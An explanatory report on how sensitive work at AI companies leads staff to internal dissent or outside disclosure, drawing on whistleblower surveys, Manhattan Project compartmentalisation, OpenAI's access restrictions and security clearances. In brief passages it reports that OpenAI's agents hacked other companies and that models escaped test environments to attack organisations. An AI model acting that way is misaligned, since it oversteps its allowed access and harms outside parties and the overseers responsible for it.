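# Sensitive work, staff dissent and disclosure in AI companies

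## How exposure to sensitive work leads to dissent and disclosure

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ people to look for dangers in the companies' systems. Some test unreleased models for harmful abilities, while others investigate security incidents or design safeguards. The term "safety-minded staff" covers these people and colleagues in other jobs who share their conviction that AI companies must prevent serious harm.

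Much of what AI company staff handle is sensitive work, meaning work whose details the company or a government restricts. Examples include an unreleased model, the records of a break-in, and a classified government contract such as Google's. Some of the people who do this work come to object to it. Internal dissent means raising the objection inside the organisation, with a manager, a formal channel, the board or colleagues. Disclosure means passing restricted information outside, to a regulator, a legislator, the press, the public, or an outside evaluator (an independent organisation, such as the nonprofit METR, that a company lets examine its models or incidents). Staff can also criticise publicly without disclosing anything, for example by signing an open letter. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand staff of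 top AI companies signed one in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced systems.

Can a company stop sensitive work from leading to dissent and disclosure, and what does the attempt cost?

### What "shielding" can mean

A company might try to keep staff from learning about things they would object to. The usual method is compartmentalisation, also called need-to-know, which gives each person only the information their task requires. Governments also investigate a person's background before granting a security clearance, which is an official decision that the person may have access to classified information.

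The company might instead give people access to sensitive information and protect itself from what they then say. It can use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which are contracts that forbid sharing specified confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, even criticism that uses no confidential information. It can also investigate leaks.

Shielding can also mean protecting staff from retaliation, which is punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of a clearance. A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. This protection also matters to people who never use it, because of the chilling effect, in which people stay silent for fear of the consequences, even about things they are allowed to say.

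These aims conflict. Limiting knowledge of an incident to six people helps keep it secret, but it also makes it easy to identify any one of them who reports it. An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a US federal agency, said in the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) that wrongdoers often use circumstantial evidence to identify anonymous whistleblowers. Compartmentalisation can also lead staff to misjudge an incident. A researcher who sees only part of it may miss that it is serious, or may take a concern to a manager or a journalist that the full record would have settled. A legal right to disclose is useful only if the company gives up some control over its information.

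Protecting staff and protecting the company conflict only in part. A manager who looks into a concern and reports back protects the employee and, quite possibly, the company's secrets too. But a company that says it is shielding staff from sensitive work may mostly be protecting itself from dissent and disclosure, and these two aims call for different measures.

### From seeing to telling

Disclosure usually follows the same steps. An employee sees something they judge to be wrong, notices that nobody is fixing it, and raises it internally. The company answers the concern, dismisses it or ignores it. The employee can then stay and say no more, resign, or take the matter outside the company.

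The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of that last choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that when a firm or other organisation, or a state, gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Voice includes raising a concern with a manager, appealing to a higher authority and trying to rouse public opinion, so disclosure counts as voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. Hirschman thought that exit could weaken voice. When parents move their children out of a bad public school, they stop complaining to its officials, who may welcome the change. By the same logic, when a safety researcher resigns in protest, the company has one fewer person inside it who will object.

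Hirschman's scheme has little room for people who neither leave nor speak. Brito Vieira (2020) makes this criticism in *The Great Wall of Silence*, a study of authoritarian regimes, and argues that silence should be a core concept alongside exit and voice. The criticism also applies to workplaces, where silence is very common and a manager can easily mistake it for consent.

Most research on whistleblowing still uses a definition from the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. Bjørkelo and Bye report in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design* that Near and Miceli define whistleblowing as current or former members of an organization disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. That person can be the whistleblower's own boss, so an engineer who tells her director about a skipped test has blown the whistle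 under this definition, even though no restricted information has left the company. The definition also covers conduct that breaks no law.

Miceli, Near and their colleagues later described the decision to report as a series of judgements. Observers decide that an activity is wrong, find that it continues uncorrected, and conclude that they are responsible for reporting it and able to do so. Only then do they weigh the drawbacks, including the risk of retaliation, against the benefits. People who never feel responsible, or know of nowhere to report, stop before that last step.

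### What surveys found at each step

The largest set of numbers comes from the US federal government. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees and studies the civil service, surveyed them in 1992 and 2010. In 2010 it invited 71,970 people and 42,020 replied. The main 2010 results cover the stages from seeing wrongdoing to suffering for reporting it. Respondents could name several recipients of their report and several effects of making it.

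| What happened | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Saw illegal or wasteful activity in the past year | 11.1% | all respondents |
| Reported it to nobody | 35.0% | those who saw it |
| Told their immediate supervisor | 33.4% | those who saw it |
| Told the news media | 0.6% | those who saw it |
| Became known as the source | 42.5% | those who reported |
| Had no reaction at all | 44.0% | those known as the source |
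| Got credit from management | 7.1% | those known as the source |
| Received a threat of reprisal | 13.3% | those known as the source |
| Suffered an actual reprisal | 21.6% | those known as the source |

When the board asked more simply whether people had experienced reprisal or been threatened with it, 36.2 percent said yes, compared with 36.9 percent in 1992. The most common forms were shunning (63.5 percent of those affected) and verbal harassment or intimidation (54.3 percent). Half reported a poor performance appraisal. The board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) gives the share of all federal respondents who had suffered or witnessed retaliation for whistleblowing: 8.1 percent in 2010, 14.3 percent in 2016 and 6.5 percent in 2021. These figures do not contradict the one-in-three figure because they are percentages of a different group.

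Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, reanalysed the 2010 answers and sorted the people who had seen wrongdoing by what they did next. Of the roughly 3,700 who could be sorted, 1,312 told nobody and 601 told only friends, family, co-workers or an unnamed party. The other 1,764, a little under half, told somebody with the power to act; 1,405 reported the wrongdoing inside their agency and 359 went outside it.

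Of the 359 who reported outside, 272 (about three in four) also reported inside. Nobody recorded which report came first, so at most three in four tried the inside route before going outside. "Outside" here includes union representatives, the police and government offices set up to receive complaints, and very few federal employees took a grievance to a newspaper.

Respondents worried more about whether they had a strong case and whether anyone would act than about their own safety. The board asked them to imagine seeing wrongdoing the next day and to say which worries would affect their decision. Whether they had enough proof would matter to 74 percent, whether the matter was serious enough to 58 percent, and the belief that nobody would do anything about it to 54 percent. Fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal would affect 37 percent. An older survey had a similar result. GAO, the audit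 office of the US Congress, noted that in 1983, 69 percent of federal employees who knew of misconduct had not reported it, and the main reason they gave was that nothing would be done.

Dungan and colleagues also tested 14 factors that might separate those who reported from those who kept quiet. Concern for other people had the strongest positive link with reporting, and each one-point rise on the five-point scale was associated with 32 percent higher odds of reporting. A one-point rise in loyalty was associated with about 12 percent lower odds, though this link weakened once the researchers allowed for how frequent and how costly the wrongdoing was. This does not necessarily contradict Hirschman's view that loyalty helps voice, because the survey measured loyalty as worry about harming the agency's reputation or one's relations with colleagues. Someone can be deeply attached to an organisation's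 purpose without much of that worry.

Only organisational factors, such as whether the agency had taught its staff how to report, predicted whether people reported inside or outside the agency; moral concern did not. If that carries over to AI companies, a company has little influence over whether its staff object, but more over where they take their objections. However, this finding is a correlation from one employer.

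### Intending to report and reporting

Real whistleblowers are hard to find, so many studies ask people what they would do instead. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a meta-analysis, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) statistically combined earlier results on both intended and actual whistleblowing, using 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people in all. Traits of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to what people said they would do than to what people had done. For example, threats of retaliation lowered the intention to report but had no clear relation to actual reporting. Job satisfaction, however, had almost no correlation with intention and a correlation of 0.19 with actual reporting. Whether whistleblowers faced retaliation depended most on the setting.

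The average correlation between intending to report and reporting was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but Bjørkelo and Bye show why this doesn't prove that intentions are worthless as predictions. The figure rests on two studies. One asked fast-food workers, in the same questionnaire, whether they would report a colleague for giving away French fries and whether they had done so in the past year. That compares a present intention with a past act, and someone who had suffered for reporting might well have resolved never to do it again. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, finds that researchers keep repeating, without testing it, the worry that hypothetical answers don't match behavior. Some gap between intention and action surely exists. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 9.4 percent of people blew the whistle when they had the chance, and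 people tend to overstate how readily they would. Nobody has measured well how large the gap is among employees with careers at stake.

Surveys of real whistleblowers also have a timing problem, because they record attitudes after the event. In an early study by Miceli and Near, people who had reported outside their organization expected more retaliation than anyone else, including those who had kept silent. This could mean that fear of retaliation does not deter people from reporting outside, or that they came to expect retaliation after doing so. Bjørkelo and Bye knew of no published field study that had measured people's attitudes first and then tracked who reported.

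The federal surveys have other limits. They record perceptions, so a respondent may have misread either the wrongdoing or the reprisal. The sample leaves out people who resigned or who lost their jobs and did not come back, which probably makes retaliation look milder than it is. The surveys also miss wrongdoing that employers hid from their staff, so fewer sightings might mean either less wrongdoing or better concealment. The kind of wrongdoing also differs from what is at issue in AI companies. In 2010, the wrongdoing that federal employees had seen was mostly waste, and only 4.6 percent named a danger to public health or safety as the most serious case.

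### Why safety-minded staff are different

The first step of the sequence is seeing something wrong, and most employees never reach it. About one federal employee in nine saw something wrong in a year. But researchers who study whether an unreleased model can deceive its testers routinely see worrying things, because their job is to find them.

Companies also select for the trait that best predicts reporting. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern seen at Meta, Google and Twitter, and then at OpenAI in 2024. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and prioritizes their work for a while. Then commercial pressure grows and the team loses its funding. Some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team while announcing that safety is now everyone's responsibility. On this account, a company can create dissenters by recruiting people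 for a purpose and then moving away from it. The account comes from a journalist who talks to such people, so it is less informative about those who stayed and were content.

According to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, US law protects federal employees who report lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or waste, abuse of power, or a substantial and specific threat to public health or safety. AI safety researchers typically worry that their company is training a more capable system before anyone knows how to control it. That may be legal even if it is reckless, and the harm lies in the future. Safety staff can rarely point to a victim or missing money, so the doubts about proof and seriousness that mattered most to federal employees are a greater obstacle for them.

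Two more differences have opposite effects on how likely staff are to disclose. According to research that Bjørkelo and Bye review, longer-serving and more senior employees are more likely to report, but Anthropic was founded only in 2021, so nobody there has long service. Safety staff, however, often deal with outsiders as part of their work, so it can be hard to tell collaboration from disclosure. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of whom had been its technical contact for METR. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the employees called a pretext.

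### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

Some information in an AI company should stay secret. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model and remove its safeguards. A detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could serve as instructions for another. Classified work may involve military plans or intelligence sources that an adversary would want to know about. Confidentiality also helps staff write candidly. An engineer who expects her incident notes to appear in a newspaper will write vaguer ones, and the company will learn less from its mistakes.

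But outsiders cannot judge a risk they cannot see. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into several companies, most seriously the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and NPR credits their report with showing the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved. The investigators called their work brief. Such access also depends on the company's consent, and a company has less reason to consent the more damaging its records are.

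The reasons for secrecy apply most strongly to details such as model weights, attack methods and military plans. A warning often needs none of these, since a regulator may only need to learn that a model failed a test or that managers skipped one. But a broad confidentiality agreement can cover these harmless facts along with the dangerous details, which leaves the warning without specifics. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Platformer found little in it that a reader could check, and noted the signatories' explanation that their agreements forbade them to say more. Readers who already doubted the signatories could take the lack of detail as a sign that there was nothing to disclose.

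## Limiting what staff know

Before it turns to contracts or leak investigations, a company can reduce disclosures by letting fewer people know about sensitive work. Under compartmentalisation, someone senior decides that a project is sensitive and names an owner for it. The owner lists the people who need the information for their tasks, and the company restricts access to the relevant documents, code, meetings and rooms to those people. A large project is split into several compartments, each with its own list, and only a few senior people belong to all of them.

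By June 1943, Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had rules on who could read secret documents. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, let people read written material if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. People who don't know what is secret can give it away by accident. Group leaders could grant access to a particular piece of information, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with a security clearance. The library kept a list of who could see which secret documents.

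Staff inside a compartment know their own part of the work in detail and know whom they may discuss it with. Other staff may know only a code name, or that a colleague has stopped talking about work, and they cannot object to a plan they have never heard of. Neither group is well placed to judge the project as a whole.

The rules fail in ordinary ways. People get careless, and night patrols at Los Alamos confiscated about thirty documents a week. Shared archives carry information across boundaries. Restrictions can also reveal information. In 1945, the bomb project suddenly stopped allowing telephone calls from its Chicago and Oak Ridge sites to Los Alamos, and the physicist Leo Szilard concluded that a test must be near. Access lists also cannot prevent leaks by people who need access for their work. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union without knowing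 of each other, were both Los Alamos scientists.

### The arithmetic of a smaller group

The case for telling few people a secret rests on a simple calculation. Suppose each of N people has a chance p of disclosing the secret within a year, independently of the others. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The rates below are illustrative.

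| People who know (N) | Yearly chance for each (p) | Chance of at least one disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 63% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 39% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 6% |

Cutting the list from 1,000 people to 50 lowers the risk from 63 percent to 5 percent if the 50 are typical, but they may well not be. The people who must know about a dangerous model include those who test it for danger, and among US federal employees, concern for others was the trait most closely linked to reporting. If each of the 50 is ten times as likely to disclose as the average employee, the risk falls only to 39 percent. In that case, the 50 accounted for half of the expected disclosures before the cut, and excluding the other 950 people removes only the other half.

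The real value of p is much harder to estimate. Grimes (2016) tried to do so in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon come out. His formula for the chance of exposure after t years is L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where he uses φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N as the expected number of leaks per year. He estimated p from three exposed secrets: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, unsound forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left African-American men with syphilis untreated. For each, he assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, then solved for p.

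| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | about 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | about 1 in 238,000 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | about 1 in 4,100 |

For a list of 1,000 people, these rates imply a yearly chance of disclosure between 0.4 and 22 percent, a range too wide to guide a company. Using the lowest rate, Grimes found that a secret needing constant upkeep could involve about 2,500 people for five years, or 1,257 for ten, before the chance of exposure passed 5 percent. He thought that secrets probably last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet, which is also the theory behind compartmentalisation.

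The formula limits the chance of exposure in the first year to 63 percent, however many people know, because φ cannot exceed 1. For 1,000 people at a rate of one in a thousand, it gives 47 percent, while the simple calculation gives 63 percent. The difference hardly matters with small groups and low rates.

The inputs are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the sample is only three cases, all of them secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that held, so p may be too high. Grimes concedes this but thinks his other choices more than make up for it. One was to count whole institutions. For PRISM he used 30,000, the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 people knew, p would be a hundred times higher. The two errors bias p in opposite directions by unknown amounts.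 Ross adds in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this type cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else. A well-run compartment is such a group.

Hagen also takes up an objection from M Dentith that is more relevant to companies. None of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst revealed misconduct in an FBI laboratory in which he had taken no part. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. Edward Snowden, a contractor, came across the surveillance programmes and disapproved. The person most likely to disclose a secret may be someone who is close enough to see it but has no stake in it, which is a reason to keep the number of people who know small. But Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors before he went outside the FBI, and Buxtun went to the press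 when managers did not take his worries seriously. Their chance of disclosing presumably depended on the answers they got, so p is not a fixed trait that a company can screen for.

The weakest assumption is that leaks are independent events. Grimes states it explicitly in a follow-up paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. But employees react to the same incident and talk to one another, and a colleague's example or dismissal changes what the rest are willing to do.

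Suppose p is 0.0001 in nine years out of ten and 0.0091 in the tenth, when something goes badly wrong. The average is still 0.001. For 1,000 people, the yearly chance of a disclosure then averages about 19 percent instead of 63 percent, but in the bad year it is above 99 percent. Even if only 50 people have access, the chance in that year is 37 percent. A company that had seen its access rules at work only in quiet years would overestimate how well they work. Dismissing several staff in response to a bad year might also make further disclosures more likely. Grimes suggests that removing members of a conspiracy quickly could spread panic and disunity among the others and raise p.

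### The Manhattan Project scientists

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, applied compartmentalisation to thousands of people. A history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists traces the rule in American uranium research back to June 1940. General Leslie Groves, who took charge in September 1942, took it much further. He wrote in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), that everyone understood their own part and "nothing more". According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves was the only person who knew about the entire project. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission.

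Los Alamos was a partial exception. Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium where scientists could discuss one another's problems. Groves complained, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules, or of engineering details from Oak Ridge and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, although the Department of Energy calls that information vital to Los Alamos.

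Joseph Rotblat, a physicist from Poland, worked there with the British team. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since he had joined to deter Hitler from using such a weapon, but he stayed. He left because he learned that Germany had given up its bomb. In an interview with Maurizi, in *Il mio no all'atomica*, he said that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him this in November 1944. Germany had in fact given it up in 1942. The news was confidential, and Rotblat said the other scientists did not have it.

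When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a thick dossier alleging that he planned to fly back to England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could refute the agents' reports because they gave dates for the conversations they described. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The New York Review of Books reports that officials threatened him with arrest if he told his colleagues. The agreed story was that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

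By then the rule against talking had spread from the bomb's design to Rotblat's reason for resigning. His own account gives little reason to think that others would have followed him had they known it. Colleagues who shared his original motive told him that they wanted to see whether the calculations would prove right, that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or that they feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms at all. Withheld intelligence also can't explain why people stayed after May 1945, when everybody knew Germany had surrendered. CERN Courier finds it remarkable how few people at Los Alamos, the site with the freest discussion, questioned whether to continue.

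More dissent came from the Met Lab in Chicago. On 2 June 1945 its head, Arthur Compton, briefed staff on the findings of the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, traces a flurry of activity to that briefing. Nine days later, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against a surprise attack on Japan and for international control of atomic power. The Nuclear Museum says it is uncertain whether Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, ever saw the report. The Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, later recalled feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists. He said they could write to Washington, or go there and talk to somebody, but never got a reaction.

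Szilard, who had sat on Franck's committee, then appealed to the president. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The 17 July version had 70 signatures, including his own. The petition was not meant for the public, so this was orderly internal dissent. Even so, according to the Nuclear Museum, military authorities stopped its circulation at Oak Ridge, where it had quickly found signers. They called it a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. The physicist Edward Teller was supposed to gather signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it, saying that scientists had no business exerting political pressure.

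That same month Farrington Daniels polled the Chicago scientists at Compton's suggestion. He counted 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff he tried to reach (Daniels, 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*).

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the militarily most effective way to bring a prompt surrender | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
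| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels treated the poll itself as secret. Section chiefs showed the questions to people individually, then returned every copy for destruction. According to *Unexpected Opposition*, another online history, somebody recast the result as 87 percent support for some form of military use. The top three options do add up to 87, but 72 of those points came from people who wanted a demonstration first. Truman never saw the poll or the petition. Groves held on to both until 1 August, five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima, and then filed them.

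Meanwhile, Groves had been looking for a way to act against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter in which he asked Winston Churchill's science adviser about a meeting. Project files also contain two later lists that sort the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates many of them left. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, though the lists alone don't show why any particular signer left.

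Staff in Chicago dissented despite compartmentalisation, though it probably delayed them, because they heard about the Interim Committee's findings only after the committee had made up its mind. Its largest effect was to keep their dissent from reaching the president. Groves controlled the route to him and could cite security whenever a petition moved between sites. Secrecy had to last only until August 1945. Hagen reports the philosopher David Coady's similar point that temporary and imperfect secrecy is enough for many conspiracies to succeed. For a company about to release a model, a few weeks of secrecy might be enough.

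The rules mainly restrained people who were willing to follow them. Szilard and Franck kept to official channels without success, while Fuchs and Hall told the Soviet Union what they knew. Both spies worked at Los Alamos, the site with the freest discussion. This is some evidence for Groves's approach, although two spies are not many to generalise from.

### Who can see what at AI companies

In July 2025 several outlets relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had begun to develop projects under a system known as "information tenting". *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) describes limits on which employees could see sensitive algorithms and new products, and gives the development of the o1 model as an example. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that only people formally "read in" to a project could open its files or discuss it. The system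 walled off even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. All of these details come from the *Financial Times*'s unnamed sources.

OpenAI was reportedly worried about espionage. SiliconANGLE (2025) says that the company sped up the changes, which included closer vetting of staff, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. But restricting information to protect it from spies also keeps it from any safety researcher who has not been given access.

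Reporting from 2026 suggests that OpenAI left much of its work open to staff. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said that it stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". They said that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the monorepo does not contain model weights. Both accounts can be true, because a company can restrict access to a few projects and leave the rest open for convenience.

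Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that a shared repository makes it easier to work across the whole codebase but doesn't isolate projects from one another. In less than 72 hours, the security startup Hacktron got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the company's monorepo, where it proposed one harmless change and stopped. According to AsiaOne, the density of the code may have deterred intruders in the past, but AI agents can now sift through it.

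AI tools also make it easier for insiders to find information, because they can search for it without knowing where it is kept. In October 2026 US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he had used an internal AI tool to find out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If a company gives all staff an assistant that can search its files, limiting what they know depends on whether the assistant gives each person only the information they are authorized to see.

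OpenAI has started to tighten its security. One of AsiaOne's sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. Staff who complained before this move had asked for more compartmentalisation. Some of them had warned leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 that foreign governments could get the technology fairly easily, and they concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Restricting access may therefore satisfy some of a company's dissenters while shutting out others. The reporting is about OpenAI and does not show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind hide unreleased projects from their own staff to the same degree.

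### What restricted access costs, and whether a few reviewers can repair it

The risk a model poses depends on what it can do, where it runs, which safeguards surround it and what has gone wrong before. In a large company, a different team may know each of these. An evaluator might discover that a model is good at breaking into computers without learning that another team is testing it on a network that can reach the internet.

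The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about the security of model testing months before the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to meet release dates. The warning changed nothing, but the two employees could hardly have given it without knowing how the company ran its tests.

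Secrecy hinders friends as well as foes, according to a study of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. In one of its examples, the British Navy chose an inferior system before the First World War, largely because of secrecy, and suffered for the mistake at the Battle of Jutland.

Secrecy can also leave the people in charge uninformed. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, Groves says that he saw no reason to tell the Secretary of War about his failure to develop the barrier, a part he needed for enriching uranium, and that nobody in the Secretary's position should have let him go "freewheeling". In another interview, published by the Nuclear Museum, he says that as far as he knew Truman had heard nothing of the project before becoming president. Truman therefore had less than four months to get used to the idea before Hiroshima.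 Google employees have argued that government work can leave the company itself uninformed, because classified networks would hide how the customer uses their models.

People usually reply that a company can keep its work secret and still have it assessed by clearing a small group of reviewers for everything. The overall risk of disclosure stays low because the group is small. If six reviewers each have a 1 percent chance of disclosing in a year, ten times that of the average employee in the first example, the chance that at least one of them does is about 6 percent.

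The Manhattan Project tried something similar. The Interim Committee had a Scientific Panel of four project leaders: Compton, Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi. According to the Nuclear Museum, it was created partly to appease growing discontent among scientists. Its members could tell their staff that the panel had complete freedom to present its views. On 16 June 1945 the panel reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". A month later, only 15 percent of the Chicago scientists polled chose immediate full use. The panel may still have been right, but its members were judging their own work, and one of them talked Teller out of circulating the petition. The panel also failed to keep the debate contained, since Compton's briefing prompted the Franck Report.

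A better review group would have members chosen by someone other than the project's leaders, a complete list of projects, and the authority to delay a release. The reviewers would need the list because they can't ask about a project they have never heard of. Even then, six reviewers would miss much of what hundreds of engineers notice in passing. Whitehurst discovered the FBI's bad forensics because he worked in the laboratory. People inside each compartment would therefore need permission to take a concern to the reviewers without asking their own manager first.

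It is less clear what the reviewers should do if the company overrules them. They would know more than anyone else about the danger but could discuss it with almost nobody. If the company were as strict about sensitive information as OpenAI was with the three safety employees it dismissed, they would risk their jobs by going to an outside evaluator without explicit permission. They could resign, as Rotblat did, without telling their colleagues why.

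## Security clearances

A company that takes on classified work cannot decide by itself who reviews it, because everyone who sees the material needs a security clearance and only a government can grant one. AI companies have also begun to adopt parts of the clearance system to vet staff who don't handle classified material. A clearance combines a judgement about someone's character with penalties that still apply after they leave the job, and the penalties matter more for a person who comes to object to the work.

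### From application to continuous vetting

In the United States, a government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor anyone who applies for a security clearance. The applicant must be a US citizen, with rare and limited exceptions. Applicants fill in a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages, long known as Standard Form 86, and lying on it is a crime. The questions cover up to ten years of addresses and jobs, as well as relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and any involvement in violence against the government.

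Investigators then check the answers. For access to Secret information they rely mostly on records, such as credit and police files. For Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know them, including colleagues and neighbours. An adjudicator reads the results and decides whether to grant the clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) describes this as a "whole-person" judgement, in which the adjudicator weighs all reliable information, good and bad, past and present. Software handles some easy cases. According to PERSEREC's *Past Achievements*, a page from the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security, automated adjudication has covered roughly 30 percent of Secret-level cases in participating defence organisations since 2009.

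Adjudicators across the government apply the 13 guidelines in a directive called *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) and resolve any doubt against the applicant. The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

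The allegiance guideline covers espionage, terrorism, sabotage and support for force or other illegal means of influencing the government. It does not cover lawful protest, so signing an open letter against an employer's military contracts is not disqualifying under it. The guideline on protected information covers companies' proprietary information as well as government secrets. Someone who once gave a journalist an AI company's internal documents could therefore be refused a clearance years later. Adjudicators can also ask about outside work for organisations that publish on defence or protected technology, which could include some of the research groups that safety staff collaborate with.

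Most clearance holders never take a polygraph, or lie-detector test, but the CIA, the National Security Agency and a few other agencies require one. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. If examiners set a fairly accurate test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. If they set it to protect the innocent, only about 40 innocent people would fail, but eight spies would pass. The same problem affects any attempt to predict a rare act, including disclosure. US law forbids most private employers to screen staff by polygraph, so an AI company could copy the clearance questionnaire but not the polygraph.

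A new clearance holder signs a lifelong secrecy agreement before seeing anything classified. Investigators used to recheck holders every five or ten years, but automated searches of criminal, financial and other records have now largely replaced those checks. Holders must also report certain things themselves, including foreign travel and approaches from journalists who want classified information.

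Britain's system is similar. The Counter-Terrorist Check, the Security Check and Developed Vetting examine applicants in increasing depth. Developed Vetting includes a long interview about the applicant's private life and allows regular access to Top Secret material. The Official Secrets Act 1989 binds people whether or not they have signed anything. Current and former members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose any information about security or intelligence from their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. For other officials and for contractors, prosecutors generally have to show damage. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The House of Lords ruled in 2002 that the Act allows no public-interest defence.

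### What a clearance does to an objector

An employee who tells a reporter that an AI company skipped a safety test normally risks dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit. If the test belongs to a classified project, the employee can face up to ten years in prison on each count under the main section of the Espionage Act of 1917. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) points out that a conviction does not require the information to have been classified, because Congress passed the Act before the classification system existed.

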